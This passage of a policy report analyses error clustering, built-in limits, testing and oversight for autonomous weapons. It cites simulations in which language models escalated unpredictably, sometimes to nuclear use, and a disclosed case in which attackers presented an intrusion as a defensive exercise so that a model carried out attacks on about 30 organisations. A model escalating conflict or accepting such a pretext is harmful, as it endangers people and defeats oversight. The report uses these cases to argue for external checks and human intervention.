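#### The 2010 flash crash

Stock markets provide some evidence of how competing programs can interact. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 10 per cent within minutes. According to the regulators' first report, one program sold a large holding in 20 minutes instead of several hours, and other high-speed programs then helped drive prices down.

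Researchers have disputed that account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, so deliberate deception may also have contributed. But the analyses Scharre reviews agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

After the crash, regulators added more "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price moves too far too quickly. More than 1,000 of these halts occurred on one day in August 2015. Scharre objects to the comparison mainly because nobody in a war can halt both sides. Each force has to build its own safeguards and cannot count on the enemy's safeguards working.

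#### War games and simulations

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran a war game set in a future Asia where the United States, China and other countries used many autonomous systems. To signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. The speed of the systems then led to escalation the players had not intended.

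The game showed how a government might plausibly make an accident more likely by switching to automatic responses as a warning. But a single game cannot show how likely that outcome is. The weapons were imaginary, and the players knew that nobody would die.

Newer simulations have often used language models as the players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five models in 14-turn simulations, with a single model controlling all eight imaginary countries in each. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but could be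 more aggressive and were sensitive to changes in the scenario.

These simulations have little bearing on a drone's targeting software. The models chose national policies from written descriptions, whereas a weapon at the tactical edge identifies objects and follows engagement rules. The models are also several generations old. Simulations would be more relevant if they had two forces' actual engagement rules interact, included realistic sensor errors, and compared automatic responses with responses that people had to approve.

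The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argues that swarms and stealthy autonomous systems could make a country fear for its nuclear weapons or command systems, and that this fear could make a false alarm much more dangerous. The article gives no data on how often such alarms would occur.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984. He studied systems that are both complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next with little time or spare capacity for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable over a long enough period, even if they are rare.

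His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Scharre retells it step by step:

1. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps.
2. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, so their water could not reach the reactor.
3. A repair tag for other equipment covered the light that would have revealed the closed valve.
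4. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened. It then failed to close, and its indicator light failed too.

All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. They had about 2,000 alarms in the control room and no way of knowing which indicators to trust.

Scharre argues that modern weapons can be complex and tightly coupled, and that they face an enemy who looks for weaknesses. Better engineering reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. He cites estimates that rigorous testing has, in some cases, reduced software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the more than 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless.

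An obvious weakness of Perrow's theory is that it gives no accident rate. An inevitable accident might come next week or in 500 years, and a commander would treat those risks very differently. Commercial aviation is complex and often leaves little time to react, yet Scharre himself notes that accidents there are rare. The theory is a reason to prepare for failures that testing missed, but it can't show that a particular weapon is too dangerous to use.

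Human intervention doesn't always help. Some of the operators' actions at Three Mile Island were mistaken, although they were using the best information they had. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disengaged after the airspeed sensors iced over. The aircraft was still flying normally, but the pilots misread the situation and stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died.

Perrow's theory most clearly supports adding slack, meaning extra time or capacity between one step and the next. An army could do this by making drones wait between attacks or by launching them in small groups. A person with good information can use that slack to intervene, which nobody can do if the next attack follows automatically within seconds.

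### Two cases from 2026

#### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Most of what the public knows comes from a New York Times investigation, which the independent Russian news outlet Meduza summarised in *NYT* (2026). According to the summary, Ukrainian investigators think the drone acted without an operator because it flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals, and because the drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting one.

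Together with the target-recognition code that investigators found, this is fairly strong but indirect evidence of autonomy. It comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

Bondar also called the strike the first documented case of its kind, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. That claim may be wrong, because an earlier entry in a public incident log, OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), reported that V2U drones had attacked groups of people, including at markets. However, a machine wrote that entry from press coverage, so the entry is too weak to overturn the claim.

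The drone that killed the three people in Zaporizhzhia most likely chose the petrol station's propane tanks as its target. According to The Insider, it then failed to get round a nearby building. It hit the wall of an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there. The deaths probably did not result from the recognition software mistaking people for something else, and it may have worked as its designers intended. The people who chose a petrol station as the destination had already put civilians in danger.

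The strike therefore shows a single error, which probably occurred in flight. Some of the other drones in the attack failed to explode, but no public evidence indicates that they shared a targeting fault or that one drone's error caused another's.

#### The oil depot in Latvia

The Ukrainian drone strike on a Latvian oil depot on 7 May comes closer to showing a common fault, although the evidence that software caused it is weaker. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reports that two drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and that the strike, about 40 km from the border, damaged four empty storage tanks. Nobody was hurt, but the defence minister lost his job. The Czech public broadcaster ČT24, in its same-day report *V Lotyšsku se zřítily dva cizí drony*, says that only one of the two drones hit the depot.

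Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russian interference, but that explanation is plausible. If it is correct, the drones may have miscalculated their position and crashed. Only the other theory, that the jammed drones locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, involves an error in choosing a target.

Several other Ukrainian drones had strayed into Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania in late March. One hit a power station chimney, and another came down on a frozen lake and exploded. If Russian interference diverted them all, they were all vulnerable to the same outside cause, like the generators at Fukushima. But investigators would need the drones' navigation records to confirm that. Nothing published so far shows that one drone passed a false position to another, or that the drones in March were choosing their own targets. The depot strike alone is a single incident, but the wider series may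 show a common navigation fault.

### People spread errors too

Scharre argues that people are idiosyncratic. One soldier may make a terrible mistake, but thousands are very unlikely to make exactly the same one.

Armies work hard to make people act alike, so many people can make the same error. Patriot crews in 2003, for example, had all learned to fire early. An order with the wrong coordinates can make every gun in a battery fire on the same village. Rumour can do similar damage. In February 1942, gunners in Los Angeles fired more than 1,400 shells at what they wrongly believed were Japanese aircraft. Once some batteries had opened fire, their shell bursts helped to convince others that an attack was under way.

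Scharre replies that people can reject an order that makes no sense. A soldier who receives the coordinates of his own base will probably assume that somebody made a mistake. This protects against absurd errors, but much less against plausible ones, such as an old record that describes a school as part of a military compound.

Once engineers find a software fault, they can correct it in every drone, whereas retraining 100 crews may take weeks. Human crews who carried out the same 60 engagements an hour and got 1 per cent wrong would take five days to make the 72 errors that the faulty fleet made in 6 hours. If engineers permanently fixed the fault after those 6 hours and the software had no others, the crews would have made more errors than the fleet by the sixth day.

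This is a strong reply to anyone who looks only at the worst afternoon. But it holds only if the engineers find the right fault and the correction reaches every weapon without causing another failure, as Knight's correction did. It also requires that 72 errors in an afternoon be no worse than 72 over five days. An army whose faulty weapons are firing on their own side could lose a battle before anyone corrects them, and faulty weapons firing on a nuclear power's ships during a crisis could start a war.

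If a fault appears in one type of drone, a force can order every drone of that type to land before it knows the cause. Supporters of minimal intervention could accept this because it does not require anyone to approve individual strikes. It works only if somebody is watching for faults and the order can reach the drones.

### Records that would settle the question

Records of incidents and near misses would be the most useful evidence, but very few are public. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) is a short machine-written summary of press coverage. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times. That figure covers only successes, so it does not show how often the weapons failed or whether they failed together.

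A useful record would contain:

- the total number of engagements, including the successful ones;
- the software version and the conditions at the time;
- when the first error happened, when somebody noticed, and when the weapons stopped;
- whether other weapons with the same software made the same error;
- whether people had a working link, and whether their intervention helped or made matters worse.

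Researchers could then measure how often errors cluster and how long each cluster lasts. If clusters were rare and short, Scharre's argument would be much weaker. If a few clusters caused most of the harm, an average error rate would be a poor guide to safety, even if it was lower than the rate for human crews.

The same accidents can look common or rare depending on what they are counted against. Two of the Patriot system's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent. A Pentagon advisory panel pointed out that the 60 batteries had probably had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, which makes the failure rate look tiny. Both rates are useful, the first for showing how often the system was wrong when it fired and the second for showing how often a friendly aircraft in its view came to harm.

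Near misses are valuable because they are more common than accidents. Scharre reports that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and that exercises had already shown that the system for identifying them performed poorly. The panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Someone with the power to ground a weapon therefore has to read the records of near misses as well as keep them.

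Armed forces have good reasons not to publish every fault while an enemy could exploit it. They could give independent investigators the full records immediately and publish them later, with sensitive details removed.

They should also count missions separately from drones. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a shared fault that appears on 1 per cent of missions, a force needs about 300 missions in varied conditions. A hundred drones flying together in the same weather count as one mission for this purpose, so 30,000 safe flights by such a fleet would amount to only 300 separate tests.

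## Can built-in limits and testing replace intervention?

If a shared fault can stay hidden through hundreds of trouble-free missions, an army that minimises intervention needs another way to contain the damage when the fault appears. Supporters of this approach rely on limits built into the weapon and on testing before use. Neither depends on an operator's attention at the moment of attack, and some limits still work when jamming cuts the operator's link to the weapon.

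### What each limit prevents

Designers and commanders have six main limits to choose from, and each deals with a different kind of error.

| Limit | How it works | Error it contains | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted target types | The weapon attacks only objects that match its target library | Attacks on things that look nothing like a target | A civilian truck that looks like a military one |
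| Bounded area | The weapon attacks only inside a box on the map | Attacks on lookalikes elsewhere | Mistakes inside the box, or a false position |
| Time limit | A clock ends the search | Attacks based on old information | A mistake in the first minute |
| Cap on engagements | The weapon stops after a set number of attacks | Repetition of a mistake | The first wrong strike, and the same mistake by other weapons |
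| Lost-link rule | The weapon holds fire, returns or shuts down when it loses contact | Mistakes that nobody could have stopped | Mistakes while the link works |
| Stop command | A person orders the weapon to stop | A fault that somebody has noticed | A fault that nobody has noticed, or any fault once the link fails |

A restricted target library works best when nothing else nearby resembles the targets. The CAPTOR mine listened only for submarines and ignored surface ships. Robert Work points out in his CNAS paper that there were no civilian objects under the sea, and that friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them. On land, a library of military trucks is much less effective because civilians drive similar ones.

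Area and time limits are connected. For example, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon of the early 1980s, flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots could be 14 km away after 15 minutes, giving a search area of about 600 square kilometres. After 30 minutes it could be 28 km away, and the area would be about 2,400 square kilometres. Doubling the time therefore quadruples both the area and the number of other ships the missile might meet.

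A geographic limit also works only if the weapon can determine its own position. If Russian interference made the drones that reached Latvia miscalculate their position, such a limit would not have kept them out of the country. A time limit is much harder for an enemy to defeat because a clock needs no outside signal.

For a cap on engagements, the worst case is easy to calculate:

largest possible number of wrong strikes = weapons in the air × attacks each may make

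Ten drones with four missiles each could make 40 wrong strikes. A cap of one attack per drone reduces that to 10, and launching two drones at a time, then waiting to learn what they hit, reduces it to 2. But under that cap, a drone that finds four rocket launchers may destroy only one of them. A single cap for the whole fleet would be less wasteful, but the drones would have to count one another's attacks, which they cannot do under jamming.

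None of these limits enables a weapon to detect its own mistakes. A drone can stay inside its box, within its time limit and within its allowance of one missile, and still hit a school bus. The limits also depend on accurate information. An officer who used the old records to draw a box around the naval base at Minab would have put the school inside it.

### One patrol, two rules for a lost link

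Suppose an army sends a drone to search for rocket launchers that are shelling a town. The drone carries two missiles and can patrol for two hours. It attacks by itself, but an operator watches the video and can call off a strike. After 40 minutes, jamming cuts the link between the drone and the operator.

At minute 55 a launcher drives out of a barn and fires at the town. At minute 90 a lorry carrying a well-drilling rig, whose folded mast looks like a set of launch tubes, parks beside a farm.

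If the rule is to stop, the drone holds fire from minute 40 and flies home. The drilling crew are safe, but the launcher shells the town. If the rule is to continue, the drone destroys the launcher and then attacks the drilling rig, which an operator with a working link might well have recognised.

To choose between the rules, the army needs to know how often each of these things happens. The table gives illustrative figures for 1,000 patrols that lost their link with 80 minutes left. The last column counts a mistaken strike as 19 times as bad as a missed launcher, the ratio used for the white van.

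| Rule after the link fails | Launchers destroyed | Mistaken strikes | Net benefit, in launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue for 20 minutes, then stop | 75 | 2 | 37 |
| Continue for all 80 minutes | 300 | 20 | −80 |

Few of the mistaken strikes happen in the first 20 minutes, because the operator was watching the area until the link failed and would have called the drone back if civilians had been arriving. The risk rises as that information ages. On these figures, a short grace period is better than either stopping at once or continuing to the end, but this depends on how much worse a mistaken strike is than a missed launcher. The drone should continue to the end if a mistaken strike is less than 12.5 times as bad, and stop at once if it is more than 37.5 times as bad.

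The table also assumes that links fail by chance, but an enemy who learns the drones' rule for lost contact can exploit it. If every drone goes home, a cheap jammer becomes a very good defence for a rocket launcher. If every drone carries on, the enemy can jam the link and put out decoys. This is a good reason to keep the rule secret.

"Stop" can mean holding fire, returning home or shutting down. A drone might hold fire and climb to regain the signal, which lets it continue its patrol if the jamming is brief. Returning home requires navigation that the same jamming may have disrupted. A mine can shut down and sit harmlessly on the seabed, but an armed drone that shuts down above a village could fall on it.

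The stop rule suits weapons that go out searching for targets, but it would be a poor rule for a ship's missile defences, because a crew that lost contact with headquarters would also lose its protection.

### What the American directive requires

Under the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended must either end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

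Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), he notes that the original limited only time and that the limit on area was added later. He concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so an all-day search of 500 square kilometres could comply if the commander intended it.

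The drone on patrol could comply under either lost-link rule. Once the link fails, it cannot get operator input, so it must end any engagement it cannot complete within its limits. The clause does not oblige it to stop while it remains inside its box and its two-hour limit. However, the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against.

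These provisions aim to reduce unintended engagements, which the Department of Defense defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Designers have to "minimize" the probability and consequences of failure, but according to the glossary this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable. It assigns a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expected to help answer how safe a weapon has to be.

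The testing provisions are demanding on paper:

- Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- Testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
- Developers must show that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.
- After the initial operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features.

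Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change beyond what the earlier approval covers. Scharre calls this added requirement particularly consequential.

He also points out that some of the 2023 wording is softer. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as intended, and now they have to provide "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more accurate, because no test can ensure that a weapon will never fail. But it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

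The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as missiles don't need those approvals. Under the old rules, this exemption covered only weapons near people, who could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that condition, so an operator may now need a working link to stop the weapon.

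According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump has ordered an update to the directive and an annual review. A new text may already exist. CSIS would like the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole AI-enabled kill chain, including software that selects targets before a drone takes off. This change would help testing, because a drone that works perfectly can still be given the wrong target.

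### The authority gap

A weapon can comply with the directive's clause on human judgement and still act before anyone has exercised that judgement, because nothing built into the weapon ensures that someone does so first. Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, calls this the authority gap in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. A commander holds the authority to use force, but a fielded system exercises it in the seconds before anyone can intervene.

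Oktenli gives three reasons for the gap. A machine that acts by default can finish before its supervisor looks at the screen. Steps that each seem harmless, such as moving, scanning and opening a file, can together cause serious harm that no check on a single step would reveal. And an enemy who controls a machine's inputs can bypass its safeguards.

His evidence for the last point is a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers presented the task to a model as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of an intrusion against about 30 organisations. This is only a loose guide to weapons at the tactical edge, because an enemy can't use words to persuade a drone's image-recognition software, but can fool the drone with a decoy or a false navigation signal.

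Oktenli's remedy has three parts:

1. A separate mechanism outside the AI checks whether it has permission to act, preferably with the help of hardware that the AI cannot control.
2. Before a high-stakes action, the system pauses for a fixed period and aborts if authorisation does not arrive.
3. The amount of human involvement depends on what the action would affect. The system might reposition itself freely, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's approval.

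On the patrol, the drone would mistake the drilling rig for a launcher, and the separate mechanism would then check the position against a map. Because the rig is beside a farm, the mechanism would request the operator's approval and wait, say, 20 seconds. With the link down, no approval would come, so the drone would hold fire. It would also have held fire at the real launcher if the barn was close to a house. For strikes of this kind, the remedy amounts to the stop rule and has the same drawback.

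The remedy is much easier to test than limits inside the AI because it relies on a small, separate mechanism that checks a position, a clock and an approval, rather than on software that recognises launchers. Developers can also update the recognition software without changing that mechanism. A force could let an approval remain valid for a few seconds after the link fails, so that a drone with target lock could finish an attack its pilot had started.

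But the mechanism can only check what it can measure. If the farm is missing from the map, or the drone has miscalculated its position, the mechanism may permit the strike. The proposal is weakest on harm that builds up from small steps, because a mechanism that permits low-stakes actions one by one could also permit a harmful series of them. Oktenli says Pentagon test ranges could try out such a mechanism, but he reports no results.

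### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a weapon fails in a fraction p of engagements, and each trial is independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who sees no failures can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean run very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means less than a 5 per cent chance, the largest failure rate still consistent with the result is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, that gives approximately:

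p = 3 ÷ n

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A shorter test can pass an unreliable weapon. One that fails in 1 engagement in 200 has a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If a single failure does occur, testers need about 4,700 trials, instead of 3,000, to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

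Even a weapon that meets the standard will make mistakes if a force uses it enough. At 60 engagements an hour, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means one failure about every 17 hours.

#### The conditions of the test

The bound applies only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. Suppose testers run 3,000 trials without a failure, 150 of them in fog. The overall bound is 1 in 1,000, but the bound for fog alone is 3 ÷ 150, or 1 in 50. If the army then fights for a week in fog, the trials have ruled out only failure rates above that second figure. Repeating one scenario 3,000 times is also much closer to running one trial than 3,000, as with drones that fly together in the same weather.

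An enemy makes testing harder because it can choose the conditions. A camouflage pattern that fools the software might appear in only 1 random scene in 10,000, but an enemy that discovers the pattern could paint it on every vehicle it has. The directive's requirement to test against an adaptive enemy is therefore sensible, but no number of trials can cover tricks the testers haven't thought of.

Simulation allows far more trials, and the directive encourages it. A million simulated flights can show how the software behaves in the simulated world. If the simulation omits a kind of reflection that interferes with the real camera, none of those flights will reveal the problem.

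#### Software updates

Testers have to restart the count of trials if an update changes how the weapon behaves. If each live trial takes half an hour, 3,000 trials take 1,500 hours, and five test ranges working eight hours a day would need more than five weeks to finish them. If the developers released such an update every fortnight, the testers would never complete a full set for any version.

A force does not have to repeat every test after every update. If an update affects only the radio, engineers may be able to show that the recognition software behaves as before. They could also freeze the recognition software throughout a campaign, but any new enemy camouflage that fools it would then keep working until the next release. If a weapon keeps learning after launch, each thing it learns is in effect an update, so an earlier run without errors is weak evidence of how it will behave next.

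### Who runs the tests

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is an independent office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The directive makes it responsible for overseeing test standards for autonomous weapons and evaluating the weapons under its oversight. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request cuts the office's funding by two-thirds.

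The budget request is only a proposal, and Congress decides how much the office receives. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would give the office more to do by making it legally responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy. The bill would also require a way to intervene in or terminate what a system is doing, fail-safes that allow manual control, and a database of failures and near misses. The House of Representatives' version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. If Congress passed the committee's provisions and accepted the proposed cut, the office would have to take on the extra work with a third of the money.

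Other parts of the Pentagon are trying to field weapons faster. A memorandum Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September covers systems that shoot down or disable drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system. Officials must reuse test results that another service or agency has accepted, and may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. When testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable, they must issue interim approvals while the longer-term paperwork continues. Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy of the memorandum (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

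There is a strong case for approving defences against drones quickly, since soldiers may die while they wait. It also makes sense to reuse test results when the conditions match. A hundred clean trials by the Army and 200 by the Navy can count as 300 if both tested the same version in the same range of conditions. But if the Army tested in a desert, its trials are weak evidence of how the system will perform at an airport in the rain.

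Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, could extend this approach to autonomous systems more widely. Its planning office is to try out a new way of buying them that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). More test ranges and better simulations would speed up testing without making it worse, but they cost money.

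Developers can also now produce software faster. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September call AI-assisted programming a "force multiplier" for speed and quality, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety. That is a sensible precaution, but reviewing code does not show how a weapon will behave in fog. If AI doubles the number of updates and test hours stay the same, each update gets half as much testing. Public evidence does not show how often autonomous weapons receive updates, so nobody outside the programmes can say how serious this problem is.

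### Good practice over a system's life

Many of the decisions that determine what a test can prove are made before or after it. The AutoPractices Project's toolkit, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), covers nine stages, from the decision to build a system to its retirement. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled it with help from 49 people in technical, military, legal and political fields.

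Before development, officials should set limits on area, time and target types, and identify uses for which AI is unsuitable. They should also decide how long a system may operate before somebody reviews or retests it. During development, engineers should record where the training data came from, so that nobody assumes a drone trained in one region will work in another. Testing should cover unusual cases and involve both independent auditors and the people who will operate the system, and not deploying it must remain an option.

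Once a system is in use, commanders should, as far as possible, keep it within the conditions its designers anticipated. They should log how it selects targets and collect data on malfunctions, as an airliner's black box does. Afterwards, a panel should decide whether to keep, update, pause or withdraw the system, and testers should retest it after any update.

In the drone patrol example, somebody following this advice would have had to decide years earlier whether the drone could operate near farms. The training records might have shown that its training data included no drilling rigs. After the mistaken strike, investigators would have learned from the log what the software had matched the rig to.

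The AutoPractices Project's toolkit advises governments to run additional tests rather than rely solely on existing results, even those of allies. Hegseth's memorandum starts from the opposite concern, that repeated tests waste time. A test record that stated the software version and the conditions in detail would address much of both concerns, because a buyer could then test only what the earlier trials had left out.

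The toolkit calls for human intervention as well as built-in limits. It recommends that human involvement increase with the risk, including ways to slow a system down, override it or switch it off. These recommendations are informed professional opinion rather than evidence. The project assumed from the start that armed forces should strengthen human agency, and it did not measure whether the recommended practices reduce wrongful strikes.

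### Where limits come close to replacing intervention

A commander can ask whether the worst outcome that the limits permit would be acceptable. In wartime, that outcome may well be acceptable for a mine that attacks only submarines and is laid in deep water that friendly submarines avoid. It may also be acceptable for a ship's gun that fires only at fast objects within 2 km and has a crew aboard who can switch it off. When a drone with target lock and a single warhead is 11 seconds from a target its pilot has chosen, there is little anyone could usefully do. In these cases, the limits achieve most of what a person could achieve by intervening with the time and information available.

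If ten drones with four missiles each search farmland for two hours, the worst outcome is 40 wrong strikes, which no responsible commander should accept. Commanders could shrink the search area, shorten the search and cap the attacks until the worst outcome was tolerable, but the weapon might then find very few targets. Limits are also a poor substitute for intervention where civilian vehicles resemble military ones, where the weapon targets people, or where a truce or a column of refugees can change the situation within the hour. An operator with a radio can sometimes respond to these problems in ways that fixed limits on time and area cannot.

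Work argues that weapons with autonomous functions have been safe and reliable in eight decades of combat. Much of that record comes from homing weapons fired at targets a person had selected. He says that the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile was never used in combat and that the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, a loitering weapon for hunting missile launchers. The record therefore provides little evidence of how well limits restrain a weapon that searches for its own targets.

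Armed forces could supply better evidence by publishing the number of trials and failures for each set of conditions, including jamming, decoys and civilian lookalikes. They could also report how often each limit stopped a weapon from attacking, and whether the attack would have been a mistake.

A trial comparing a machine acting alone with one checked by a person should give both the same limits. If the operator then made no practical difference, supporters of minimal intervention would have a strong case for that weapon in those conditions. But when errors are rare, such comparisons need many trials. If an operator cut wrongful strikes from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 23,500 trials of each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No force is likely to run that many live, so most would have to be simulated, with enough live trials to check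 that the simulation predicts the real failures.
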